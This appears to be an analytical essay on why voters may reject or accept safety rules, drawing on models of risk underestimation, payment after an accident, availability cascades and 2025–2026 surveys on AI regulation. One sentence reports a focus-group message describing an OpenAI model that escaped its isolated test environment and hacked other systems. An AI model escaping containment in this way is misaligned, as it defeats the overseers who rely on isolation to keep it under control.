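When only some people underestimate a risk, voters tend to reject a safety requirement where it is most needed. Pauly and colleagues divide voters into those who already use a safety measure, those who wrongly refuse it, and observers to whom the risk doesn't apply. If everyone benefits at least slightly when others are safer, a requirement will pass when 40 per cent of voters refuse the measure, because the other 60 per cent will vote for it. When 60 per cent refuse the measure, the requirement will fail, although it would correct 50 per cent more mistakes.

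Large externalities can change this result. Suppose that, in an accident, each refuser's use of the measure would also prevent 37,500 units of harm to the community, spread evenly over all voters. The more refusers there are, the more each one gains from making the others comply. Once refusers make up more than 80 per cent of voters, even they see a total benefit above 100, so everyone supports the requirement. The requirement fails only when refusers make up between half and 80 per cent of voters.

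Support can also fade after a law passes. Pauly and colleagues discuss workers who know a job is dangerous when they take it but gradually come to think it safer. Before starting, they would accept a future rule requiring safety equipment. Later, they would rather have the money than the equipment and would favour repealing the rule. Businesses that use AI agents for a year without a serious mistake might similarly turn against an approval step they once supported. Slow legislatures are an advantage here because they make repeal harder.

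### Paying only if harm occurs

Pauly and colleagues suggest giving people the safety measure free and charging them only if an accident happens. The charge is the measure's cost divided by the true probability of an accident. If the measure costs 100 and the probability is 0.01, the charge is 10,000.

| | At the true probability, 1% | At the perceived probability, 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the measure | 200 | 40 |
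| Cost if people pay 100 in advance | 100 | 100 |
| Expected cost if people pay 10,000 after an accident | 100 | 20 |

Voters now expect a benefit of 40 for a cost of 20, so they accept. Their mistake no longer matters because it reduces the expected benefit and the expected cost by the same proportion. The scheme even works for people who think they are safer than average, since they expect others to pay most of the cost.

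Someone still has to pay for the measure before any accidents happen. Voters who believe the chance is 0.2 per cent expect the charge to bring in only 20 per person, so they would object to the government advancing 100. The scheme therefore needs a guarantor, such as an insurer, that believes the true figure and will cover any shortfall. If the guarantor set the charge at 11,000, it would make an average profit of 10 per person, and voters would still accept it because they would expect to pay 22.

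The charge can be too large for people to pay even for ordinary accidents. For airbags, Pauly and colleagues calculate that it could exceed $25,000. People could pay in instalments, but insuring against the charge would defeat its purpose, because they would again face the upfront cost of 100, this time as a premium. The scheme also fails if people judge the probability correctly but underestimate how much the measure helps. A voter who thinks the measure reduces the loss by only 8,000 won't agree to pay 10,000.

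Voters may also accept compensation financed by taxes after a disaster. Suppose each person has a 1 per cent chance of losing 20,000, and nobody can prevent the loss. Voters who put the chance at 0.2 per cent won't pay a fair insurance premium of 200. But if the government promises to compensate every victim and divide the bill equally afterwards, they expect to pay only 40 in tax. Because they dislike risk, they value the protection at slightly more than that. Pauly and colleagues call this *implicit mutual insurance*. It loses support if people believe their own risk is 0.2 per cent but everyone else's is 1 per cent, since they would then expect to pay 200 in tax.

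American disaster relief developed partly in this way. Congress gave Alaska generous aid after its 1964 earthquake, and a California congressman later asked for "the same treatment" when his state flooded. Support for compensation alone weakened after tropical storm Agnes caused unusually large losses in 1972. In 1973, Congress largely made flood insurance a condition of getting a mortgage in flood-prone areas. Pauly and colleagues think it plausible that Agnes raised people's estimates of the risk and showed that some areas were more exposed than others.

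A government could compensate victims of fraud committed with AI in the same way, though compensation doesn't prevent the fraud and may lead people to take fewer precautions. Neither form of payment after the event works for an AI catastrophe. If the chance of harm were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100, the charge for a measure costing 100 would rise to 10 million per person. The expected revenue from a household with only 50,000 would be 0.5, far less than the measure's cost.

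A catastrophe also ruins many of the people who would have to pay for the losses, all at once. Pauly and colleagues assume that losses are independent, so most people in their model are unharmed and can pay for the few who are harmed. If a disaster destroyed much of the economy, too few people could pay, and there might be no government able to collect the money.

An airbag reduces the damage from a crash that still happens, so people could pay for it afterwards. A test that stops the release of a dangerous AI model may prevent the disaster altogether. If payment were due only after a disaster, nobody would ever pay for a test that worked every time. Someone therefore has to pay in advance to prevent catastrophes.

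### When fear spreads

Voters in the example would accept the measure at its full cost if their λ rose above 0.5. A frightening event can raise λ well above that level. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 2007) describes an *availability cascade*, in which people find a danger more believable because others keep talking about it, and then talk about it more themselves.

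Some people join in because they treat others' fears as evidence. Suppose a resident puts the chance that a site is poisoned at 1 in 1,000, and each independent report should double that estimate. After hearing from three fearful neighbours, the resident raises it to 8 in 1,000. But if all three neighbours had read the same newspaper story, the estimate should be only 2 in 1,000, so the resident's estimate is four times what it should be (λ = 4). Others join in to avoid disapproval, and people with doubts keep quiet, which makes the fear look more widely shared than it is.

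Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to a site where a company had dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978, after alarming press reports, a resident, Lois Gibbs, organised protests that attracted national attention. The state agreed to move 239 families, and in 1980 President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more, shortly after a flawed study of residents' chromosomes leaked to the press. Partly because of the publicity, Congress passed a law on hazardous waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to clean-up. Later studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

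Officials in 1978 didn't have those later studies, so their response may have been better than it looks in hindsight. Kuran and Sunstein also accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. In the voting example, a campaign that raised λ from 0.2 to 0.6 would lead voters to accept a worthwhile measure. If it raised λ to 4, they would pay up to 800 for a measure worth 200.

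AI campaigners are looking for messages that could have this effect. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026. The consultancy recommends a story that begins with current problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then tells how an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment and hacked others, and ends with future catastrophes. Focus groups can't show how the wider public would react, but the order makes sense if vivid recent events make later dangers easier to imagine.

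Abstract warnings seem to have had less effect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that the much-publicised 2023 statement on extinction risk, or other warnings from prominent people, increased public interest in AI regulation. A serious accident could quickly raise that interest, as accidents did for nuclear power.

To limit harmful cascades, Kuran and Sunstein propose protecting civil servants from sudden public pressure and creating an accessible scientific database of risks. An AI incident database that gave rates as well as counts could serve this purpose. It would have to exist before an accident, because people who suspect a cover-up may not trust a database the government sets up afterwards.

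### What voters say about AI rules

People in many countries say they want AI regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals that differed in whether they promoted safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals that promoted safety than those that promoted innovation. They preferred safety in every country, though the preference wasn't statistically significant in China.

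In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, respondents who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found that perceived risk also predicted support for slowing or banning advanced AI in American data from 2023. Trust in government predicted support in that survey too, but not in Lundgren and Tallberg's. The two surveys asked about different policies, so distrust of government may matter more for a ban than for regulation in general.

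American polls from 2026 found that voters want more regulation. In a representative sample of adults surveyed that spring, majorities across the political spectrum said the government had done too little about AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that majorities of likely voters in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and that 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The 86 per cent figure may depend on the question's wording, since few people would turn down an off switch with no drawbacks.

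Support for regulation in general is also a poor guide to how strict voters want it to be. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), 93.4 per cent of people who thought current rules were too lax supported legal requirements for AI, but so did 72.9 per cent of those who thought the rules were too strict.

These results are consistent with Pauly and colleagues' model. Most voters don't train AI models, so they are observers of a rule for developers. They expect the rule to make them safer and don't expect to pay for it. The model predicts that observers will support such a rule even if they underestimate the risk, and even if it costs developers more than it is worth. Lundgren and Tallberg didn't ask respondents what they would accept in higher taxes, higher prices or slower service in exchange for the proposals.

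One survey did mention a downside of regulation, though for the country as a whole. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of American voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI to China. On those terms, more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. Competition with China may therefore be a stronger argument among officials than among voters. It could still limit support for a treaty, since Lundgren and Tallberg found that Chinese respondents preferred national to international rules and American respondents had no clear preference.

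If voters already want strict rules for developers, the obstacle may be that few of them push for those rules. Pauly and colleagues allow for people who ignore politics unless they have enough at stake. Suppose a rule is worth 10 to each of 100 million voters and costs five developers 100 million each, for a net benefit of 500 million. If nobody contacts a politician over less than 20, the developers will lobby against the rule and the voters will do nothing. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) begin their study of public attitudes by noting that AI has not become a strongly polarising political issue, which may also give parties less reason to compete over it.

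Lawmakers may also have different preferences from their voters. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people with high levels of education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did. If politicians and their advisers share those views, they could adopt weaker rules than most voters want, even without lobbying.

A poll could test whether underestimating the risk is part of the problem by asking people about rules they would have to pay for, such as compulsory approval for their own AI agents. If they rejected an upfront cost but accepted a charge payable only after an accident, Pauly and colleagues' explanation would look right. If they accepted both, legislators who still refused to act would find it harder to blame voters.
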